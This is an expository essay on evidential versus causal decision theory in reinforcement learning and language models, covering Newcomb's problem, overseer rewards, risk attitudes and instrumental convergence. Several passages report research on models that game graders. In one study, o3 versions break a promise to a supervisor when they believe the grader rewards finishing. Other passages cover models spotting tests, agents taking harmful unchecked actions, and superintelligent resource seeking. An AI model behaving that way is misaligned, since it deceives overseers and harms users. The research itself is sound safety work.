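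This justifies reading an action's advantage as a measure of what the action causes, at least when the program's records cover everything that influenced its choices. The gap between evidence for success and causing success can return if one part of the program uses a camera image to choose actions and another part estimates their values without it, or if the program pools records from different periods. If it mostly used X in summer, when the repairs were easy, and Y in winter, the season would be a confounder even though every choice was random.

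MacDermott and colleagues describe a corresponding difference in the information the two decision theories require. To apply EDT, we need only observe how similar agents fared after each choice. To apply CDT without knowing the causal structure, we would have to assign choices at random, in a way that no predictor could foresee. When experiments are impossible, a causal model can sometimes replace them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes agents that explicitly represent the causes in their environment, for example in a diagram. If the workshop had recorded how difficult each repair was, a program with the right diagram could calculate 0.5 and 0.6 from the old records.

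### Models that take their own actions as evidence

Language models are a kind of sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A sequence model trained on an expert's behaviour can act by predicting what the expert would do next and doing it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how this can go wrong.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with even odds. The model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. In the training data, a prize follows every time the expert opens box 1 and every time the expert opens box 2, so P(prize | a) = 1 for both actions. Now the model has to pick a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The correct probability is

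P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2,

where θ is the location of the prize.

The error can grow as the model acts. Suppose the expert is right only 90% of the time, and the model picks box 1 twice before seeing what is inside. If it treats each pick as an independent choice by the expert, the first raises its probability that the prize is in box 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, even though neither pick provides any information about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that makes the same mistake by treating its own guess that cheeseburgers are on the menu as evidence that they are.

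They distinguish this problem from confounding in recorded data. The workshop program misjudges the effects of the mechanic's past actions, whereas the sequence model treats its own actions as if an informed expert had chosen them. To correct this error, the model should treat its past actions as interventions and learn only from their results. It then in effect samples a possible location for the prize from its current beliefs and acts as the expert would if the prize were there, which is called Thompson sampling.

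Standard reinforcement learning already treats actions as causes of success rather than as evidence for it. Its models of the environment do not include the agent, and an action only selects which probabilities apply to what happens next. But Ortega and colleagues point out that programs that act by assuming a high return can treat that return as evidence about their situation, even though it contains no such information because the user picked it.

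*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless proposes agents that follow a form of EDT. One reason is practical, since large sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. The other is that EDT lets agents cooperate in ways that CDT does not. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. EDT recommends cooperating because each copy's choice is excellent evidence about the other's, while CDT recommends defecting because neither choice causes the other.

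The two papers are compatible because a copy's choice is correlated with what the other copy does, whereas an uninformed imitator's guess is not correlated with what the expert knew. Conditioning on an action is an error only if the model relies on a correlation from somebody else's behaviour that does not hold for its own.

### What learners do in Newcomb's problem

Suppose a program faces Newcomb's problem thousands of times and learns from the money it receives. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers a learner that does whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. Its average reward approaches E[R | one box] when it takes one box and E[R | both boxes] when it takes both. An EDT agent compares these same quantities, so the program learns to take one box.

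*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It covers value-based learners such as Q-learning and proves that a broad class of them cannot settle on taking one box. The difference comes from what the predictor can foresee. Let p be the probability that the program's policy takes one box.

A predictor with access to the program's random numbers can predict the action itself. If it predicts each action with 90% accuracy, the action values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, whatever p is. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning environment, where rewards depend on actions in a fixed way. Standard learners therefore learn to take one box.

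A different predictor might know the policy but not the random numbers. Suppose it samples an action from the policy and reads its own sample correctly 90% of the time. It then fills the opaque box with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, whichever action the program goes on to sample. In dollars,

Q(one box) = 1,000,000 × (0.1 + 0.8p)

Q(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × (0.1 + 0.8p) + 1,000

V = 101,000 + 799,000p.

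The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns $900,000 on average. But taking both always has the higher action value. If the program takes one box 95% of the time, the opaque box is full in 86% of rounds, including the rounds in which the program experiments with taking both. It earns an average of $860,000 from one box and $861,000 from both, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both averages fall, but taking both still earns $1,000 more. The program ends up taking both boxes and earning $101,000 on average.

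This second predictor cannot foresee the program's random choices, so those choices serve as an experiment. The action values therefore measure the effect of an action while the policy stays fixed, which is what CDT compares. The first predictor foresees the random choices, so action and prediction remain linked, and the action values are the conditional expectations that EDT compares.

Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work, but we can calculate what REINFORCE would do in this simple choice. REINFORCE assumes that the policy's parameters do not affect the environment's probabilities, which is false when a predictor reads the policy. Increasing p raises V at a rate of 799,000, which is a gain of 800,000 from the predictor's response minus a loss of 1,000 from leaving the transparent box. The expected REINFORCE update contains only the loss, Q(one box) − Q(both boxes)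 = −1,000, so it too moves the program towards taking both boxes.

Environments can respond to a policy without anyone reading a program's code. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that each choose at random every day between a careful and an aggressive style, when other drivers cannot tell which they have chosen. This experiment may show that careful driving is better. But if a company makes all its cars careful and other drivers find out, those drivers may cut in front of the cars more often, which makes journeys longer and reduces the safety benefit.

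### Policies that training can settle on

The result about Newcomb's problem is an instance of a general theorem. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. When the predictor reads the policy, always taking both boxes is ratifiable and always taking one is not, because taking both has the higher action value under either policy. If the agent always takes one box (p = 1), the values are $901,000 for both boxes and $900,000 for one. If it always takes both (p = 0), they are $101,000 and $100,000.

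Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner meets two conditions, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Its probability of picking an action with the highest estimated value must approach 1, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy settles. Suppose such a learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action. Once its estimates were accurate enough, it would stop taking that action, so the policy would not have settled. Q-learning meets the second condition if it keeps trying every action, uses suitable step sizes, and faces an environment whose responses change smoothly with the policy.

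If the learner does not keep exploring, the theorem guarantees only that the actions it continues to take are equally good. An action it never tries could be better. A program that began by taking one box and never tried taking both could therefore keep earning $900,000, so its failure to explore would help it here, though such a failure does harm in most environments.

At least one ratifiable policy exists in any environment that responds smoothly to the policy, but the learner may fail to find it. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, Death predicts whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and goes there. Suppose survival is worth 10, and Death goes to Aleppo with the same probability x as your policy does. The action values are then 10(1 − x) for Aleppo and 10x for Damascus, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This is also the best policy. But a Q-learner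 that takes its highest-valued action except when it occasionally experiments never chooses evenly between two actions, so it cannot settle on any policy.

A softmax learner, whose probability of taking an action rises smoothly with the action's estimated value, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners found it reliably if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy takes each action equally often, and learning pushes the learner away from that policy whenever it gets close. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a softmax learner almost surely never settles on a policy in this problem.

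A learner that settles on a policy may still choose badly. Suppose a program plays against an opponent that uses the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because a program that switched to a while its opponent kept choosing b would get nothing. But always choosing a would earn twice as much. Philosophers dispute whether rational choices have to be ratifiable. The theorem does not resolve this dispute, since it concerns only where training can stop.

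### Comparing whole policies

A learner can avoid the loss in Newcomb's problem by comparing policies instead of actions. If it takes one box for a thousand rounds and both boxes for another thousand, it will average about $900,000 a round in the first set and $101,000 in the second, even if the predictor reads only the policy. Bell and colleagues report that earlier work usually finds that such learners reach the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Oesterheld's result therefore applies whenever the predictor tracks what the learner evaluates, whether that is an action or a policy.

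A causalist can approve of this method too, because the learner picks a policy before the predictor reads it, which resembles making a binding commitment before the prediction. In practice, though, a program that can face many situations has far too many policies to try separately, which is a large part of why designers use action values.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does evaluate whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that cannot assign a sensible probability to every hypothesis. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy whose expected value is best in the worst case. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are 1 and 10, and a predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy. A policy that takes one box with probability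 p earns

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

on average. This rises with p if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, which means that α is greater than 0.55. The agent took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it, as it should.

This result provides little evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues told the agent all the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The worst-case rule also had little effect on the result, because with the odds known, an agent that maximised ordinary expected value over whole policies would have made the same choices.

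### When an overseer gives the reward

In all these cases the reward is the money itself, but designers often base an agent's reward on how good an overseer judges its action to be. The overseer needs a way to estimate the value of actions, so there are two decision theories, the overseer's and the agent's. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, works out which of them determines the agent's choice.

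If the overseer sees how much money the agent wins, it doesn't have to estimate anything, so the overseer's decision theory makes no difference. An agent that follows EDT takes one box, and an agent that follows CDT takes both.

Suppose instead that the money goes into an account the overseer cannot see, so it must base its score on the agent's choice alone. An overseer that uses conditional expectations gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. One that uses causal expectations, and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, gives 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's choice causes its score, so EDT and CDT both recommend whichever choice scores higher, and the overseer's theory determines what the agent does.

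Once the agent has taken both boxes, even an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that $101,000 is the best estimate of what the agent won. But if the overseer gives scores that match its best estimates, the agent will take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. To get the agent to take both, the overseer has to give scores it knows are inaccurate.

Oesterheld concludes that if designers want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices, the overseer must give rewards before it observes the results, although this makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning. He assumes that the agent already has beliefs and a decision theory, but his second case also matters for agents that are still learning. If an overseer always gives 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, the rewards depend only on the action, so a Q-learner would learn to take one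 box even if the predictor could read only its policy. This works only if the overseer judges by the predictor's general record. An overseer that knew the agent's exact policy would realise that the sampled action gave no further evidence about the opaque box, and would give the higher reward for taking both.

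## How trained agents choose when outcomes are uncertain

The mathematics of training determines which actions become more probable, but a trained program could pick those actions for many different reasons. To learn how it chooses means to its goals, we need to know what it is aiming at, if anything, and then offer it choices where one action makes the goal more likely and another has higher expected value.

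### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training an agent on reward, at least with policy-gradient methods, does not necessarily make it want reward or treat everything it does as a means to getting more. Suppose a designer trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as a tendency to grab things that look like rubbish. Later, the robot learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it seek that. If it already aims to get rubbish into bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually turn it into an agent that cares about something else.

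Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward and for reaching red objects. Theorems about convergence to the policy with the highest return do not show that agents will aim at reward either, because they typically require the agent to keep trying every action, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

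Turner is right that training an agent on reward does not imply that it will aim at reward, but the argument is weaker as a prediction about language models. The robot knows nothing about reward when its training starts, whereas a language model has already read about reinforcement learning in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. *Demand characteristics*, named after the cues that let people in psychology experiments guess what the experimenter wants, argues that a model can score higher by reasoning about what its training rewards, and that training then reinforces this reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, which an agent can pursue without unnecessary reasoning about means.

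The best evidence on this question comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

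A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding tests, the late version was also more likely than the earlier one to use a programming style that the grader preferred according to the documents, even when users or leaders preferred another style. When the documents described users and leaders with conflicting preferences and didn't mention the grader, the model's responses changed relatively little over the run.

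Putting the grader's preferences in documents instead of the prompt was a sensible precaution, because models sometimes recognise a conflict between the grader's preferences and the users' as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such conflict as a test and submitted the code that users preferred.

These results show that reward training can make a model's choices depend on what it believes the grader rewards, but not that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal. Turner's stricter definition requires a "reward optimizer" to reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The late version of o3 broke its promise to finish the task, so it did not face that choice. Asking a model about its motives may not help much,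 since *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that almost any question touching on reward sets off long reasoning about the test's real purpose.

### Finding out what an action is for

If we cannot assume that an agent's goal is reward, we need a way to infer its goals from what it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be just as good for it, provided the other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

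This test separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the money were coming anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The test also identifies instrumental goals. A robot that has to fetch coffee may first need to get beans, but it would skip that step if somebody had already supplied them, so getting beans is an instrumental goal.

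The formal definition compares the agent's actual policy π with an alternative π′. The agent intends the outcome O if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with O fixed as it would be under π),

where EU is expected utility by the agent's own lights. We may fix O in only some of the possible circumstances, and we must fix no more than is necessary to make the inequality true. An action can also have several intended outcomes that count only together. For example, someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce a tax bill, when no one of these would be enough.

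Suppose a bicycle is worth 1 to Rhys, and 50 of the 500 tickets in a raffle for it cost him 0.05 in total. Buying them is worth 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and buying none is worth 0. Now suppose he gets the bicycle whenever those 50 tickets would have won, even if he doesn't buy them. Buying none is then worth 0.10, so he has no reason to buy. Giving him the bicycle in any 25 of the 50 winning draws would also be enough, because buying none would then be worth 25/500 = 0.05, the same as buying. By this definition, he buys the tickets with the intention of winning, although he will probably lose.

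The definition depends on what the agent believes, which gives a plausible result in Julie's case. Julie presses a button without knowing that Black would step in if she did not. She thinks she will get what she wants only if she presses it, so she intends to get it by pressing, whether or not pressing promotes her goal. But we cannot use the definition to find out whether an agent values means for raising a probability or an expected value, because it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

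For real systems, Ward and colleagues use a version without utilities, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy in the altered environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets reward for collecting a coin. In the usual training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on these levels, it still went to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course for the coin. The first agent illustrates Turner's point about red objects, since it learned to pursue something that had always accompanied reward.

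They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which they told to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When they told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first and then "banana". The model seems to have pursued a means to its goal, although the prompt had stated both the goal and the necessary step.

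Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, naming the explosive made the model either recognise what the instructions were for or give more weight to avoiding harm. With a language model, we can usually guarantee an outcome only by adding words to the prompt, and those words can affect the model's behaviour in other ways.

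We can also leave the outcome uncertain and either make it worthless or break its connection with the action. Abel and Ho describe the classic experiment of this kind, in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. A rat that soon stops going to the old place was probably going there to get water, while one that keeps going was probably acting from habit. The rat must have few chances to relearn, because even a habit would fade after enough trips without water. Similarly, to find out whether a trained program presses a button as a means to reward, we should tell or show it that the button is disconnected and watch what it does before any further training.

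Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take a more statistical approach. They ask how much more probable a policy would be if it were derived from a randomly chosen reward function than if it were picked at random. In small artificial environments, a simple classifier could often tell the two kinds of policy apart. This approach could help identify agents that pursue a goal, but it would not show whether they would stop if the pursuit became pointless.

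### Choices that separate the accounts

Once we know an agent's goal, we can offer it choices on which the accounts of means disagree.

| Choice | What one answer suggests | What the other suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of one bicycle, or a 2% chance of twenty | The 10% chance: it raises the probability of getting any | The 2% chance: it raises the expected number | It has little use for more than one bicycle |
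| Eight bicycles for certain, or a coin flip for twenty | The certain eight: it gives extra weight to bad results | The coin flip: it maximises the mean | Each further bicycle is worth less to it, or it has misjudged the odds |
| Cooperate or defect against a near-copy in a prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate: it treats its choice as evidence about the copy | Defect: it counts only what its choice causes | It cares about the copy, or repeats an argument it has read |

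A single answer is weak evidence of how an agent chooses. Because of Bordley and LiCalzi's result about random targets, we should define success before the agent chooses. We could tell the agent that Rhys needs one bicycle for himself, and then that he is a dealer who wants as many as possible. An agent that can fit its means to the goal should switch from the first raffle to the second. If it picks the same raffle both times, it may be following a fixed rule.

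We need to see more of the agent's choices to interpret its preference for the certain eight bicycles. If it prefers them only because each extra bicycle is worth less to it than the last, its choices should not show Allais's pattern, which no assignment of utilities can explain. We should also tell the agent the odds, because an agent that has to learn them from experience can come to avoid risk without disliking it.

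### The hot-stove effect

A learner that repeats whatever has gone well will tend to avoid risky and unfamiliar options, because it may abandon a good one after early bad luck and never find out that it was good. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this bias the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such a learner corrects its overestimates, because it keeps choosing the options it overrates, but does not correct its underestimates.

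Suppose a program can choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher mean reward. The program starts with the correct value for the sure option, tries the gamble, and keeps choosing it as long as the gamble's average reward so far is at least 0.5. It therefore abandons the gamble as soon as its losses outnumber its wins.

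Let x be the probability that this ever happens. The program loses its first gamble with probability 0.45 and gives up at once. Otherwise it is one win ahead, and must lose that lead and then fall one behind, which has probability x². So

x = 0.45 + 0.55x².

The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55, and the smaller one is correct because the odds favour the gamble. The program therefore abandons the gamble, which is the better option, about 82% of the time. If it must try the gamble ten times before it can give up, it still abandons it about 67% of the time. With 100 compulsory tries, it does so about 28% of the time.

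This program would look risk-averse in an experiment, but it always chooses by expected value. It takes the sure 0.5 because it has learned to estimate the gamble's value at less than 0.5. If it could use the correct odds, it would choose the gamble.

Occasional random choices reduce a learner's bias toward safe options, but the bias can last a long time. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies a learner that usually takes the option with the best average so far and picks at random less and less often. Suppose one lever always pays 0 and another pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both pay 0 on average, so the learner has no reason to prefer either, but the paper proves that its probability of choosing the safe lever approaches 1 over time.

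The learner favours the safe lever because its estimate of the risky lever changes faster when it is high than when it is low. While the risky lever's average is above zero, the learner pulls it often, so the average soon changes and may fall below zero. The learner then pulls it only when experimenting, so the average can stay below zero for a very long time. If the risky lever has a strictly higher mean, the learner eventually favours it. But in simulations where the safe lever's reward was 0 and the risky lever's averaged 0.1, the bias towards safety remained large for a long time first.

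Correcting the bias is hard. One method divides each reward by the square root of the action's probability, which gives more weight to results from actions that the learner was unlikely to take. This makes the learner neutral between the two levers if it experiments enough, but it can fail when there is a third option. Dividing by the probability itself removes the bias from the estimates but makes the learner prefer risk. A more reliable method adds a bonus to each option's average and shrinks the bonus as the learner tries the option more often, so that a few bad results cannot rule the option out. Denrell and March point out that such protection also makes the learner spend longer on options that really are bad.

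There is some sign of the same effect in deep learning. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained neural networks to choose repeatedly between a guaranteed payment and a risky one, using rules that made them more or less averse to risk. The network trained to be risk-neutral came out slightly averse, and the paper suggests that random exploration during training was the cause. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) found a stronger preference among learners that could choose which of several advisers to follow, with learners favouring advisers that were more consistent but offered lower rewards for reaching the goal. Those advisers also imposed smaller penalties for each step, so the learners may have been avoiding penalties instead of risk.

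### Rare disasters

The hot-stove effect makes risky options look worse than they are, but when the risk is a rare disaster, an option can look better than it is until the disaster happens. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents in this situation. A user makes a harmless request, such as freeing up disk space, and the agent can either act at once or check first. Acting at once usually works and takes less effort, but in about one episode in ten it causes harm because of a hidden fact, such as the user still needing the files. Checking almost always prevents the harm but slightly reduces the reward.

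Dong and colleagues trained three open models with GRPO and with their own method, TAP, which gives much more weight to the worst attempts in each group. The table shows how often two of the models caused harm in episodes where the danger was present. SafeTask contains 1,295 business tasks, and CAPE-Bench contains pairs of tasks that differ only in the hidden fact.

| Model and tasks | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
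|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |

The third model, Gemma-3-4B, showed the same pattern: GRPO increased harm and TAP reduced it. Acting at once had a higher mean reward on these tasks than checking first, so Dong and colleagues attribute the harm to training agents to maximise mean reward. Checking would have raised the probability of finishing the task without harm, so the GRPO agents were not learning to maximise that probability.

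Their follow-up experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they made the negative rewards four or eight times as large, most episodes with a hidden danger still ended in harm, even though checking may then have had the higher mean reward. This is probably because GRPO divides each attempt's credit by the standard deviation of its group's rewards.

Suppose acting at once earns 1 if all goes well and −10 in a disaster, which happens 10% of the time, while checking always earns 0.9. Acting at once then averages −0.1, so training on the plain mean would favour checking. Now consider groups of eight attempts in which half the attempts check:

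- In about 66% of groups, no disaster happens. The rewards differ by only 0.1, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this into an advantage of +1 for acting at once and −1 for checking.
- In about 29% of groups, there is exactly one disaster. It receives an advantage of about −2.6, and would receive the same if the penalty were a hundred times larger. Including the disaster, the attempts that acted at once average about −0.37, and those that checked average about +0.37.

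Over all the groups, the update strongly favours acting at once, so the agent becomes less likely to check. In this example the agent learns to take the action that usually gives slightly more reward, even though that action has a far lower expected reward. The experiments are therefore better evidence about GRPO's rescaling than about agents that maximise expected value.

They also don't show whether the trained agents weigh the danger at all. An agent could act immediately because it judges the risk worth taking, or because training has removed its habit of checking. We could test this by telling the agent that hidden dangers are common in a particular task. If it weighs risks, it should then check more often.

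A language model may estimate probabilities well without basing its choices on them. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, asked language models to choose between a safe and a risky investment after showing them images that had no bearing on the payoffs. Pleasant images made the models choose the risky investment 16.8 percentage points more often. When asked separately how likely the risky investment was to be good, the models gave probabilities that were close to correct and hardly changed with the images. A model that chose by combining its stated probabilities with fixed payoffs would not shift its choices in this way, whether it was maximising expected value or the probability of some result. So we cannot learn how a model chooses from the probabilities it states alone.

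### Cooperating with a near-copy

Choices between acting on evidence and acting on causes are easier to set up for language models than for people, because a model can really face a copy of itself. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps, and collected ten answers at each level.

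When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the scores, the models fell into distinct groups:

- Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, and went back to defecting at higher scores.
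- GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rose.

The six models' choices roughly matched evidential decision theory, while GPT-5.4 mini's roughly matched causal decision theory. Concern for the other player does not seem to explain the cooperation. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons the models gave in writing. These reasons mostly concerned the model's own payoff and rarely included the players' total welfare. As the score rose, the argument that similar reasoners will reach the same decision appeared more often, in up to 96% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose choice it could not affect.

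Two models that both follow EDT could start to cooperate at very different scores if they interpret the score differently. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If the score s is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and otherwise it makes the opposite one, then cooperating has an expected value of 3s and defecting has an expected value of s + 5(1 − s). Cooperation is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. But most of the models that worked through such a calculation assumed that the other player would defect whenever it was not matching their choice. Defecting then has a value of 1 whatever the score, and cooperation is better if s is above one third.

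Other results fit EDT less well. Gemini, Grok and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were rather than how similar. An agent that used its choice as evidence about the other player should be affected by whether the score was informative, but not by whether it was expressed as similarity or difference. But the models' choices changed in sensible ways when the payoffs changed, so they were not just responding to the word "similarity".

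More capable models seem to favour EDT more. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 for this, and credit Oesterheld and colleagues with first establishing the trend in 2025. Those evaluations measure the attitudes models express, and Zheng's experiment suggests that their choices may not match. The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are also among the most discussed puzzles in decision theory, so a more capable model may simply be better at reproducing arguments it has read.

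Ordinary reward training is unlikely to have produced this cooperation. If two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma and each picks its action with its own random numbers, defecting has the higher action value whatever policy they share. Learners that compare action values will move towards defection, just as they move towards taking both boxes when a predictor can read only their policy. Models that cooperate with their copies probably learned to do so from text or inferred it from the prompt.

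### Separating reward training from pretraining

The same question arises for any result about a language model. If a trained model prefers guaranteed payments to gambles, it might have learned this preference from rewards or from human writing about money. We cannot answer the question by looking at the final model alone.

Reward training also depends on what pretraining provides, because a policy gradient can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this by altering models before their reward training. One version first learns to produce a particular sentence 20% of the time and random film quotations otherwise. Another first learns the opposite of the target behaviour. The reward is the same for every version, so differences in what they learn must come from their starting points.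 Two models with different starting points could likewise receive the same rewards for the same gambles and end up with different attitudes to risk.

Another useful comparison is a model trained on random rewards. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trains one copy of a model this way, using the same data and number of steps as for the other copies. If this copy improves as much as a properly trained one, the rewards cannot have taught the improvement. The ability must have been latent in the model, and training only brought it out. This control matters because earlier work found that random rewards could produce most of the usual improvement in the same family of models.

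By this standard, the studies of o3 and of hidden dangers are more informative than the study of cooperation. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from a single training run, and Dong and colleagues trained copies of the same models with different learning rules, so both can attribute a change in behaviour to reward training. Kundu and colleagues compared finished models from different companies, and those models differ in pretraining, rewards and much else.

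A good experiment on attitudes to means would train several copies of one model on the same gambles but with different rewards. One copy would get 1 for winning anything, another would get a reward proportional to the prize, and a third would get random rewards. The experimenter would then tell the copies the odds of some new gambles and see whether they chose differently. The new gambles should include much larger prizes, because what the copies learn from small stakes may not carry over to large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* points out that developers who want cautious AI systems can feasibly train them only on small gambles, but need them to stay cautious when the stakes are astronomically high.

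## What each view implies about agents seeking resources

Money, energy and computing power help with so many goals that a capable agent might want them whatever else it wanted. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warns of this tendency in superintelligent agents, which would far exceed humans at prediction and planning. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even calculating digits of pi. In many situations, an agent with such a goal would still have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anything that threatened it. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different goals will pursue similar means.

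Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, sets out the argument about resources in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever the agent's goals are, acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes them.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

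The conclusion follows from the premises, and most philosophers accept the first premise. Whether the second is true depends on what "promotes" means. Bostrom officially says that convergent means are those that "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", which suggests that promoting a goal is raising its probability. But his pi-calculating agent turns against humanity when it expects this to yield more digits, which suggests that promoting a goal is raising expected value.

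### Extreme resources rather than what?

Sharadin argues that probabilists should compare pairs of actions, so the second premise is incomplete unless it specifies an alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between the two. Sharadin compares this to the claim that, almost whatever Brett wants, he will do better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. The claim is true, but it gives us no reason to fear Brett unless those are his only options. We could keep agents from having to choose between extreme resources and none by guaranteeing them all a moderate income.

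A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be more worrying, because moderate resources are often available. But Sharadin argues that many goals give an agent no such reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and becoming too rich would defeat the goal of being middle-class.

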